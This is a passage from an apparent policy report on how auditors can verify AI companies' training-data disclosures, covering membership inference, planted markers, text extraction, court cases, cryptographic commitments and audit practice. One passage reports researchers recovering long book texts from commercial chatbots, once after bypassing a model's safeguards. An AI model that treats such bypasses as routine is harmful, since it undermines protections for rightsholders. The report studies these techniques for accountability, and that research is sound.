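A company could use a similar argument in its defence. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) describe an auditor who presents a membership test to a judge. The company replies by running the test on texts that closely resemble the flagged one but that the model was not trained on, and the test flags many of these too. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests can detect that a model has memorised a group of similar examples, but cannot reliably identify which of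 them were in its training data.

Researchers who train their own models can supply the missing control. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled up one of the strongest known attacks, which compares a model with many reference models trained for the purpose. Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and they trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack did better than chance, so training leaves a detectable trace, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

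The most informative experiment so far came in October 2026. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the order in which it was used. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, but inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair were matched for type, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one to insert. The institute's own version of the model served as the control, since it was trained on the same data except where documents were inserted.

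Their main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one document from each pair inserted once. Seeing a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 per cent on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs, so the effect was real, but it varied so much between documents that it rarely showed whether a particular one had been inserted. Even with the ideal control, which no outsider would have, the main test caught 3.8 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. At those rates, 79 per cent of flagged documents would be members if half the candidates were, but only 17 per cent would be if 5 per cent of candidates were. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6 per cent of members.

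With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5 per cent of full scientific papers. Repetition made more difference than document type. For scientific papers, the share caught at a 1 per cent false alarm rate rose from 6 per cent after one exposure to 14 after two, 41 after four and 79 after eight. These figures are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for most levels of repetition. Still, they suggest that an auditor would have a better chance of detecting a news agency report that hundreds of sites had copied than a post on a photographer's own blog.

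The experiment also quantifies Rezaei and Liu's objection. The model became better at predicting even scientific papers that the researchers never inserted, because it had seen thousands of similar ones. This indirect gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from inserting a paper once. An auditor who compared a publisher's papers with unrelated texts could easily mistake the indirect gain for the effect of training on those papers.

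A commercial model might be harder or easier to test than OLMo 2 1B. The trace fades as training continues, and documents inserted near the start of the run kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. Most web text goes into the earlier and much longer pre-training stage, so its trace has more time to fade. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot had less impact, leaving 89 per cent of the average effect. But OLMo 2 1B is very small by current standards, and Duan and colleagues found that tests tend to work slightly better on larger models.

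### Testing many documents at once

A publisher usually has thousands of articles, and weak evidence about each may add up. In dataset inference, the auditor scores many texts suspected of being in the training data and many comparable texts that the model cannot have seen, then tests whether the two averages differ. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined scores from individual paragraphs into scores for documents and collections. They argue that membership inference works on large language models, but only with several documents at a time.

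In the OLMo experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 of a standard deviation. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the average must be about 2.49 standard errors above zero. The auditor therefore needs about (2.49 / 0.71)² = 12.3 pairs, which rounds up to 13.

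The result depends heavily on the reference model, as Banaei and colleagues showed with three alternatives.

| Reference model | AUC for a single document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The published version from just before the last stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A full repeat of that stage, with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The identical run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

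An outsider has none of these for a closed model. The Commission could use its implementing rules to demand an earlier saved version of the model, which would correspond to the first row. A provider would need complete records of its training data to supply the second or third, so an inspector would do better to ask for the records.

Thirteen documents are enough only if the auditor also has 13 well-matched texts that the company did not train on. Proponents of dataset inference suggest using unpublished drafts. For example, a newspaper could compare its published articles with earlier versions that it never released.

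Zhang and colleagues object that publishing an article changes the rest of the web. If a newspaper reveals a scandal and other sites quote its report, a model trained only on those sites will predict the published version better than the draft, even if the provider respected the newspaper's opt-out. The newspaper could reduce this problem by testing articles that nobody quoted, but it would have trouble proving that nobody had quoted them.

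A collection test also can't show which documents the company used. A positive result for 500 articles from a newspaper might come from 100 of them. The result could be enough to challenge a company that denies using the newspaper at all, but a journalist still wouldn't know whether the company had used her work.

### Markers planted before training

A publisher can avoid most of these difficulties by planning ahead. In one method that Zhang and colleagues consider sound, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. When a new model appears, the site measures the probability the model assigns to the real number and compares it with the probabilities of other numbers the site could have drawn. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top.

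This gives the false alarm rate that ordinary tests lack. If the site has N possible numbers and accuses the company only when the real one ranks among the top k, the chance of a false alarm is at most k/N. With a billion possible numbers and a cutoff at the top 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million. To save time, the site could compare the real number with 999 others chosen at random. If it accused the company only when the real one ranked first, the chance of a false alarm would be one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the site chose the real number at random and that the choice could not have influenced the model in some other way. To convince a sceptical judge, the site could deposit its numbers with a notary on the day of publication.

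A watermark instead spreads the signal throughout the text. For example, a publisher can use a secret random rule to choose between synonyms, then later test whether the model assigns higher probability to the chosen words than to the alternatives.

A model may not memorise a marker that occurs only once in its training data. In 2024, Wei, Wang and Jia tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, for random codes that already occurred in its training data. They could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times. The same year, Meeus and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Long sentences repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of about 0.75, but shorter ones repeated 100 times left no usable trace. Developers also filter out duplicates, which might remove a sentence repeated 1,000 times. A publisher would do better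 to spread many different markers over its site and test them together.

Markers could help show when text was copied, which other experiments leave open. A newspaper that opts out on 1 March could start using new markers the same day. If tests showed that a later model had been trained on them, the text must have been copied after the opt-out. The newspaper would still have to rule out copies on other sites, since anyone who republishes an article may copy its marker too.

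The publisher must also be able to measure the probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not return. The method cannot show whether a model was trained on books, pictures and articles that companies collected before anyone marked them.

### Extracting memorised text

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, the auditor hardly needs a statistical control. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage has an average loss of 2 per token, or a typical probability of about 14 per cent. The probability that it would write a particular 50-token passage is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 in 10⁴⁴. Zhang and colleagues count such extraction among their sound methods because coincidence is so unlikely to explain it. The passage must be distinctive, though, since a model can complete a list of the months or a common software licence without having memorised any particular copy.

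With open weights, researchers can calculate the probability that a model will produce a passage without generating it. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues did this for dozens of books and more than a dozen open models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For that probability to reach 50 per cent, the model has to give each correct token a probability of nearly 99 per cent on average.

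Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the 50 per cent mark for passages covering 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. An earlier Llama model of similar size did so for only 4.4 per cent, although Meta had disclosed that that model's training data included Books3, a large collection of pirated books. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13 per cent. An auditor who tested only a few pages of that novel would probably have found nothing.

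Commercial models are harder to test because companies hide the probabilities and add safeguards against reciting protected text. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues still recovered long stretches of books from four of these models. They counted only long, nearly word-for-word matches and measured how much of each book these covered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of one book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 per cent of the Harry Potter novel.

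The companies have since replaced all four models, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. They also can't be used to rank the companies by how much they copied, because GPT-4.1 may have memorised less or had a better safeguard. Under the fourth copyright measure in the Code of Practice, companies should have safeguards that prevent recitation, but these also hide evidence from auditors. With access to the weights, an official evaluator could test the model without the external filter.

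An extracted passage doesn't show where the company got the text. Fans have copied parts of Harry Potter onto many websites, so a model might learn famous scenes without being trained on a copy of the book. That explanation becomes less plausible as the extracted passages get longer and cover more of the book. The auditor must also switch off web search, or the chatbot may quote a page it has just looked up.

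### What courts have made of the evidence

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court compared the answers with the original lyrics and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. In its view, a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover that copy. The ruling was open to appeal.

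The same court took a similar view in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. According to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*, the 2026 judgment bars Suno from producing close imitations of six German songs without permission. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a British journalists' union magazine, says the court heard academic research on extracting training data and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or a recording in compressed, slightly inexact form. The court also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting round its download restrictions, which an auditor could not have learned from the model's output alone.

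The High Court in London reached a different conclusion in November 2025, in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an infringing copy, but the judge disagreed because the model does not store the pictures. Getty won a limited trade mark claim because some generated pictures carried imitations of its watermark, which works much like an accidental marker. A year later, Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

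Courts in Munich and London disagree about whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorised, but an Article 53 audit doesn't have to settle this. Either way, a model that can recite an obscure song almost certainly learned it from a copy of the lyrics, and the auditor can compare that with the company's documents.

Without evidence of what a model was trained on, a copyright case can reach court with its facts unclear. In *Like Company v Google*, the case on the mining exception now before the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian press publisher sued Google after the Gemini chatbot used articles from its news sites. AFP's *Google Gemini May Break Press Copyright Rules* (2026) calls it the first generative AI case to reach the court. The Hungarian judges who referred the case also asked about training. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, warned that the referral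 was "factually murky" and urged the court to be cautious.

On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026), one of the court's advisers, gave his view in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. He presumes that the chatbot retrieved the articles from the web when answering questions, and thinks this may infringe the publisher's rights. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) described the opinion as a setback for Google.

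Szpunar still offers provisional views on training. He thinks it involves copying protected works but doesn't conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably harm rightsholders. The court doesn't have to follow his opinion. If it agrees that the training questions are hypothetical, it may leave them for a case with better evidence. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (July 2025) gave 2027 as the earliest date for a judgment.

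### Refuting and confirming a summary

A positive finding can show that a public summary is false if the summary makes a definite claim and the auditor can rule out other explanations. The table gives three hypothetical examples.

| Claim in the summary | Finding that would contradict it | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The provider acquired its latest data in March 2025 | The model recognises markers first published in May 2025 | The chatbot looked up the page, or the summary covers another version |
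| All the books are licensed or out of copyright | The model recites most of a recent novel that nobody licensed to the provider | Websites had copied long parts of the novel |
| The provider did not train on users' conversations | The model recognises markers that the auditor entered only in conversations with the chatbot | Someone posted the markers elsewhere |

One well-supported contradiction is enough to fault a summary, because the summary has to be accurate. But many published summaries contain few claims that an auditor could contradict. If a company says only that it used "publicly available web pages", a recited newspaper article doesn't contradict it. Even a complete summary could omit the website the article came from, if that site was outside the top 10 per cent of scraped domains.

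A negative finding is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company used a document. If the test catches 3.8 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members, a negative result lowers that chance only to 49.3 per cent. Even the test in the earlier example, which catches 20 per cent of members, would lower it only to 45 per cent. The test may miss a document because the company used it once, early in training, or put a filter in front of the model.

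A better test would help with individual texts, but it still couldn't confirm that a summary is complete, because an outsider can only test for texts that they suspect the company used and have a copy of. An auditor could test 10,000 newspaper articles, get no positive results, and still miss a private archive of medical records that nobody outside the company knew about.

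## Inspecting training data and records inside the company

An auditor with access to the company's systems could find that archive in the data inventory or by reading training documents at random. US courts have made Anthropic and OpenAI hand over records and data to the people suing them, and these disclosures provide some evidence of what such an inspection can find.

### The records

| Record | What the auditor can check | What could escape |
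|---|---|---|
| Data inventory | Whether the public summary gives the same datasets, domains and sizes | A dataset that nobody entered |
| Licences and invoices | What the company paid for, and whether the terms allow AI training | Data the company got for free |
| Crawl logs | Which pages the crawlers copied, and whether the site had already opted out | Pages that came from someone else's crawl |
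| Filtering code | What the software removes, by running it on test documents | Manual removals, or an older version of the code |
| Deletion logs | What the company erased, when, and on whose orders | Deletions outside the logged system |
| Training configurations | Which datasets went into which run, and how often | Files that changed but kept the same name |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Whether the model's progress fits the data the company lists | Small additions to that data |

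The auditor can also check whether the token counts add up. Suppose the company collected 40 trillion tokens through crawls, purchases and downloads, and its filters removed 24 trillion, leaving 16 trillion. If the training configuration lists 17 trillion distinct tokens, either 1 trillion came from a source missing from the inventory or the filtering records are wrong. The auditor should take the training count from the software that ran the training, because a company could leave undeclared data out of a report it wrote later.

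An inventory entry that reads "licensed" may be true but incomplete. According to the publishers' brief in the New York Times case, as reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium under a licence that covered only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. An auditor would have to read the licence to see that training a commercial model might fall outside it.

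### Sampling the data

An auditor who doesn't know what to search for can draw documents at random. If a source makes up a share p of the documents, the chance that n random documents all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting the source at least once, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

An auditor has to sample about 3,000 documents to find an undisclosed source that makes up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, and about 3 million to find one that makes up a millionth. At a minute per document, one person could read the smaller sample in 50 hours, but the larger would take about 25 years of full-time work. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, a millionth is still 10,000 documents, which could be everything a small magazine has published.

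Sampling documents at random is a poor way to find books, which are long but few. Suppose books supply 5 per cent of the tokens and web pages the rest, with an average of 130,000 tokens per book and 1,000 per page. Books then make up only about 0.04 per cent of the documents, so an auditor would need to sample about 7,400 documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one book. If the auditor instead draws tokens at random and looks up the document each came from, 59 draws give the same chance.

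The auditor also has to recognise material from an undisclosed source when it appears in the sample. Cleaning may have removed the title and copyright notice from a page of a pirated novel, and if the auditor recognises only half of such pages, the sample must be twice as large. If the company fails to produce 30 of 3,000 sampled documents, all 30 could come from the undisclosed source, so the auditor can't rule out that it makes up 1 per cent of the corpus.

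This problem has already come up in court, over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The Times and other news companies allege in *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) that OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10 per cent of the sample. An order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* had set out a sampling protocol in advance, with two samples of 5 million rows each and a list of search terms that included the newspapers' names and "paywall". An auditor should also settle the samples and search terms beforehand, along with what happens when a document is missing.

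If the auditor suspects a particular source, it is better to search the whole corpus, but the auditor must first define a match. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group of papers seek judgment only on articles that pass two tests. At least 80 per cent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the company's copy, and the two texts must share a sequence of 16 words. For a 500-word article, the first test requires at least 399 of 498 three-word sequences. The 80 per cent threshold allows for a changed headline or a missing paragraph, while the 16-word sequence makes a chance match unlikely. The two groups leave weaker matches to a jury.

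### Tying the data to the model

All this depends on the company showing the auditor the data it used, not a copy with a pirated collection removed.

The company can rule out later changes by committing to its data before training. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing every document, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating this until one hash is left. The company deposits the final hash with the auditor or a notary. Later, the auditor picks a document number at random, and the company hands over that document and the hashes needed to recompute the final one. If the result matches the deposited hash, nobody has altered the document since the deposit. With 10 billion documents, each check requires 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

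The deposit doesn't show that the company trained the model on the deposited collection. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a protocol for that, which they call proof of training data. The company gives the auditor the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The protocol has three main parts:

1. Before training, the company combines the hashes of all its documents with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, which makes it very hard to construct a cleaner dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
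2. The auditor tests what the model had recently learned at each checkpoint. A model predicts text it has just been trained on slightly better than similar text held back from training, and this advantage fades later. By testing about 1 per cent of the documents, the auditor can see whether the advantage appears where the company's records place it.
3. The auditor retrains suspicious segments. Starting from one checkpoint, the auditor trains the model on the listed documents and measures how far the result is from the company's next checkpoint. Hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to allow a margin.

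Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which they trained themselves on 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested the memory effect on published models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their tests could detect invented checkpoints, two training runs spliced together, and documents that the company listed but had not used. Apart from retraining, the new tests used 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

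The protocol is weaker at detecting undeclared additions to the training data, which matter most for Article 53. The memory test can't detect them, because the auditor has no copy of the undeclared documents. Retraining part of the run can reveal them if the auditor chooses the right segment. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent computer code to one segment, the retrained weights differed measurably from the reported ones. Suppose a run has 18 segments and the auditor retrains three at random, using a sixth of the original run's computation. If the company added data to nine segments, the auditor has a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one, but if it added data to only one, the chance is 17 per cent. Unusually large changes between checkpoints can point to the right segment, though a modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that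 their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

The protocol is also far from proven at the scale of commercial models. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the GPT-2 model used to test it took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 15,000 times less than the threshold at which the Act's rules normally begin to apply. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the less compute-intensive tests alone would take 1.3 × 10²³ operations if their compute grew in proportion, which is enough to train a small general-purpose model. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model writes much of the training text during training, so the company can't hash it beforehand.

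A zero-knowledge proof would let the company keep its data and weights secret from the auditor. The company commits to them with hashes, expresses the training as a very long set of equations, and gives the auditor a short proof that secret values matching the hashes satisfy the equations. But proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) wrote that proving the whole training of a large language model still took too much computation to be practical.

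Their own method proves only how well the finished model predicts texts chosen by the auditor. The company commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts. For the operations they covered, computing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. An auditor could use this to measure a closed model's loss without trusting the company's figure, but would still need a membership test, with all its weaknesses, to draw conclusions about the training data.

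Other researchers have tried to reduce how much a company must prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning, which usually takes much less computation than pre-training. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. This could reassure a hospital that a model was trained on approved records. But a rightsholder needs proof that the company used no other data, which is hard to give without checking the steps where the company could have added some.

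For now, an inspector would have to rely mainly on ordinary records. A company can easily falsify one inventory, but it is harder to make storage bills, job logs, old emails and the memories of several engineers all match it.

### What US lawsuits have revealed

American courts can order both sides in a lawsuit to hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using Books3, a collection of pirated books, according to a 404 Media report quoted in infoDOCKET's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025). Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025) puts the collection at about 183,000 titles. The evidence showed that Anthropic had also downloaded at least 5 million copies from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021 and at least 2 million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July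 2022, according to the court's *Order on Fair Use*. Before discovery, the authors had therefore known of less than 3 per cent of the pirated copies.

Discovery also produced staff messages that no test of the model could have revealed. According to the *Order on Class Certification*, an Anthropic co-founder wrote "just in time!" about the new pirate library, and a colleague replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to Z-Library, which the new library had copied.

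As Authors Alliance explains, Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books, kept everything in a central library, and selected different subsets to train different models. A book's presence in the library doesn't show that a particular model was trained on it, so an auditor needs the training configuration for each model. The judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement in US law, but that building a library of pirated books was not. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle the case.

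Authors suing OpenAI allege a more deliberate concealment. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 mentioned two collections called "Books1" and "Books2". The plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) states that OpenAI had called them "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally and changed the names for publication. This is one side's account, and much of the public version is blacked out. If it is right, a training summary that used the published names could have looked complete without showing where the books came from. An auditor should therefore trace every dataset to its original source.

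The authors suing OpenAI also say that it deleted both collections in 2022 because of legal concerns, and that it has never deleted any other training collection. OpenAI has said it deleted them "due to non-use". A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal legal communications about the reasons, but the district judge reversed that order in February 2026, as JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved* reports. Even a court with broad powers may therefore be unable to find out why a company deleted its data.

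The New York Times case shows how difficult a supervised search can be. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. The court ordered it to set up a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the news companies' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. In their sanctions motion, the news companies say they suffered nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and stopped searches they had started, and that its engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine. The news companies then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

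The news companies allege that OpenAI had search tools all along, and that this came out only when its witness testified again in April 2026. The court had ordered the second session after finding the witness poorly prepared for the first. A month later, OpenAI said that a dataset of 78 million conversations it had resisted handing over had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The news companies hadn't noticed it. Access to a machine is of limited use to an auditor without an index of its contents and an engineer who has to answer questions about them.

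OpenAI rejects the accusations. It says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery and that the news companies want to avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The sanctions motion was still pending in September.

Despite these problems, the search produced much more than tests of the model did. The news companies claim rights in 10.8 million works, and OpenAI acknowledges that their experts report finding 6.3 million of them, or 58 per cent, in its training data. Experts for three of the publishers also tried to make the models reproduce articles. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they used models that the public can't use and more than 250 million prompts, but recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of those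 publishers' works. OpenAI cites this low figure as evidence that its models rarely copy, but it also shows how little an auditor can learn about training data from outputs alone. The two percentages cover slightly different groups of works, however, and OpenAI hasn't conceded that it used the 6.3 million.

As of early November, the judge had not decided whether the copying was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

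### Secrets, privacy and contracts

Companies have good reasons to be wary of inspections. The brief quotes a view from OpenAI that a model's performance is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". If that is even roughly true, a competitor who learned the data mixture and filtering rules could save years of experiments. Inspections also take up engineers' time, which a small company may not be able to spare. In a lawsuit, the inspectors work for the company's opponents, who may base new claims on anything the inspectors find.

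Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion means a later inspector can't recheck the evidence, but the first inspector could keep hashes of the files, which would let a successor confirm that the company was presenting the same ones again.

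Even an inspector bound by confidentiality will remember the company's filtering methods if they later work for a competitor. The company can reasonably ask for a waiting period before such a move, and for the inspector to see only what the question requires. For example, an inspector checking a list of scraped domains doesn't need to know how the filters rank documents. Checkpoints need stronger protection than inventories because they contain the model's weights.

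Training data also contains names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and it may include users' conversations. OpenAI objected in a court filing that an order to keep all of ChatGPT's output threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025)). The law firm Duane Morris sees a growing tension between openness about AI systems and privacy law (*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025)). In a later dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the magistrate judge found that removing identifying details, together with a court order restricting use of the conversations, gave users enough protection (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)).

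Removing too many details can make records useless, however. According to the news companies, OpenAI first delivered the conversations with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and the judge called the result unusable. An auditor could avoid some of this problem by asking for counts instead of texts. To check whether a company trained a model on users' conversations, the auditor needs to know which files went into the training run and where they came from, and may have to read only a few of them.

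A licence may forbid the company from showing its terms to outsiders. Such contracts commonly make an exception for disclosures required by law, which would cover a formal request from the Commission but perhaps not a voluntary audit. The company can negotiate a clause in new licences that allows disclosure to auditors. For existing licences, it could black out the price and show only the parties, works, dates and permitted uses, which are what matter for Article 53.

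### Missing records and other companies' models

A company may have deleted a dataset to save space, to respect a privacy request or to hide an infringement. An auditor can't tell which from the missing data alone, but can ask for the deletion log, backups and the configurations of every model that used the dataset. It would help if companies kept each deleted dataset's name, source, size and hashes. These details take up little space and contain none of the dataset's text. Frequent inspections could tempt companies to keep fewer records, though a company that can't explain its sources would have trouble meeting its documentation duties.

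Developers use a method called distillation, in which they train a small model on a larger model's output to give it some of the larger model's abilities. The small model's inventory may correctly list 500 billion tokens of synthetic text and name the model that generated it, but the records usually don't trace the text any further back. An auditor can search the synthetic text for song lyrics that the larger model reproduced, but a search won't find a pirated textbook if the larger model explained its facts in other words. To trace the textbook, the auditor would need the larger model's records, which belong to another company if the developer used a competitor's model.

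A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model may have no records of the original training. The auditor can still check which base model the firm used by comparing the published weights with the weights the firm started fine-tuning from. The auditor has to ask the base model's provider about the original data.

A firm might also claim to have trained a model from scratch when it started from someone else's. An auditor should be able to detect this from the first checkpoint. An untrained model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000, while one that starts from a trained model has a much lower loss on ordinary text. If the firm hasn't kept that checkpoint, the auditor could reconstruct the starting weights from the seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol.

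### Secure rooms, remote queries and tiered disclosure

The disputes in the New York Times case suggest some conditions for a secure room on a company's premises. Auditors should be able to install their own software after a security check, and the company shouldn't be able to stop a search or read the search terms. The room needs a backup of the results and a log that both sides can inspect, so they can establish who erased a file. Choi and colleagues suggest using a computing cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from the internet. The company would reveal only hashes of its data and weights outside the cluster, and would load the matching data and weights inside it.

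In a remote query, the auditor writes a search, the company runs it on the training corpus, and the auditor receives only the number of matches or a few short extracts. This suits questions about a particular newspaper or author, but the auditor has to trust the company's search. To test it, the auditor could first draw 100 random documents in the secure room, then include them among the texts it asks the company to find. If the search finds only 90, it probably misses about a tenth of similar documents. The company shouldn't know which texts are the controls, or it could make sure those searches work.

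Under tiered disclosure, the level of access depends on the question being asked. The public can read the summary, and a rightsholder can find out whether a particular domain or work was used. The auditor sees inventories, token counts and crawl logs, and only a few named people can open documents, contracts or checkpoints. Most checks could stop at the inventories if the totals matched. The company and the auditor should agree beforehand on what would justify access to the next tier, for example a gap of more than 1 per cent between the token counts in the inventory and the training configuration. Otherwise, the company could refuse further access when the auditor finds a reason to request it.

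## What other mandatory audits show about independent auditors

No law requires a provider to hire an auditor to check its compliance with Article 53, so there is no record of how well such audits work. Independent audits are compulsory, however, for large online platforms, some hiring software and the accounts of listed companies. Researchers and regulators in these fields have seen how auditors behave when the client pays them and the criteria are vague.

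### Large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses the auditor and, as Google (2025) notes in a report on its own audits, pays for the audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and may not audit it for more than 10 years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data, staff and premises and may not interfere with the choice of samples.

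The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The standard is "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. Limited assurance is less demanding, because the auditor reports only that it found no sign of a serious error.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. For the other two, Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no overall opinion. One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so these results look worse than they are. An auditor who checks 80 duties, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach, will give a negative overall opinion 55 per cent of the time. Only 6 per cent of the conclusions on individual duties were negative,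 down from 11 per cent the year before.

For the first round, in 2024, KPMG's count is more reliable than Zornetta's, although KPMG audits some of these platforms and so has an interest in how the system looks. KPMG's percentages imply 16 negative overall opinions out of 19. Zornetta's table shows breaches at only eight services and omits a breach at the fashion retailer Zalando that the article itself describes.

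In the first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), auditors often gave no conclusion on provisions where the Commission was already investigating. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that EY skipped 14 such provisions for Facebook and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY argued that the Commission might have contrary evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law and points out that audits matter most for these duties. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice to guidance from an industry group and suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

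Auditors have some reason to worry about contradicting the European Commission. The consultancy FTI concluded that X gave researchers proper access to its data, while the Commission's preliminary findings were that it did not. But withholding an opinion can also do harm. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam advertisements properly, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). EY had withheld its opinion on Meta's risk assessments in 2024. A critical opinion then might have warned the public two years earlier.

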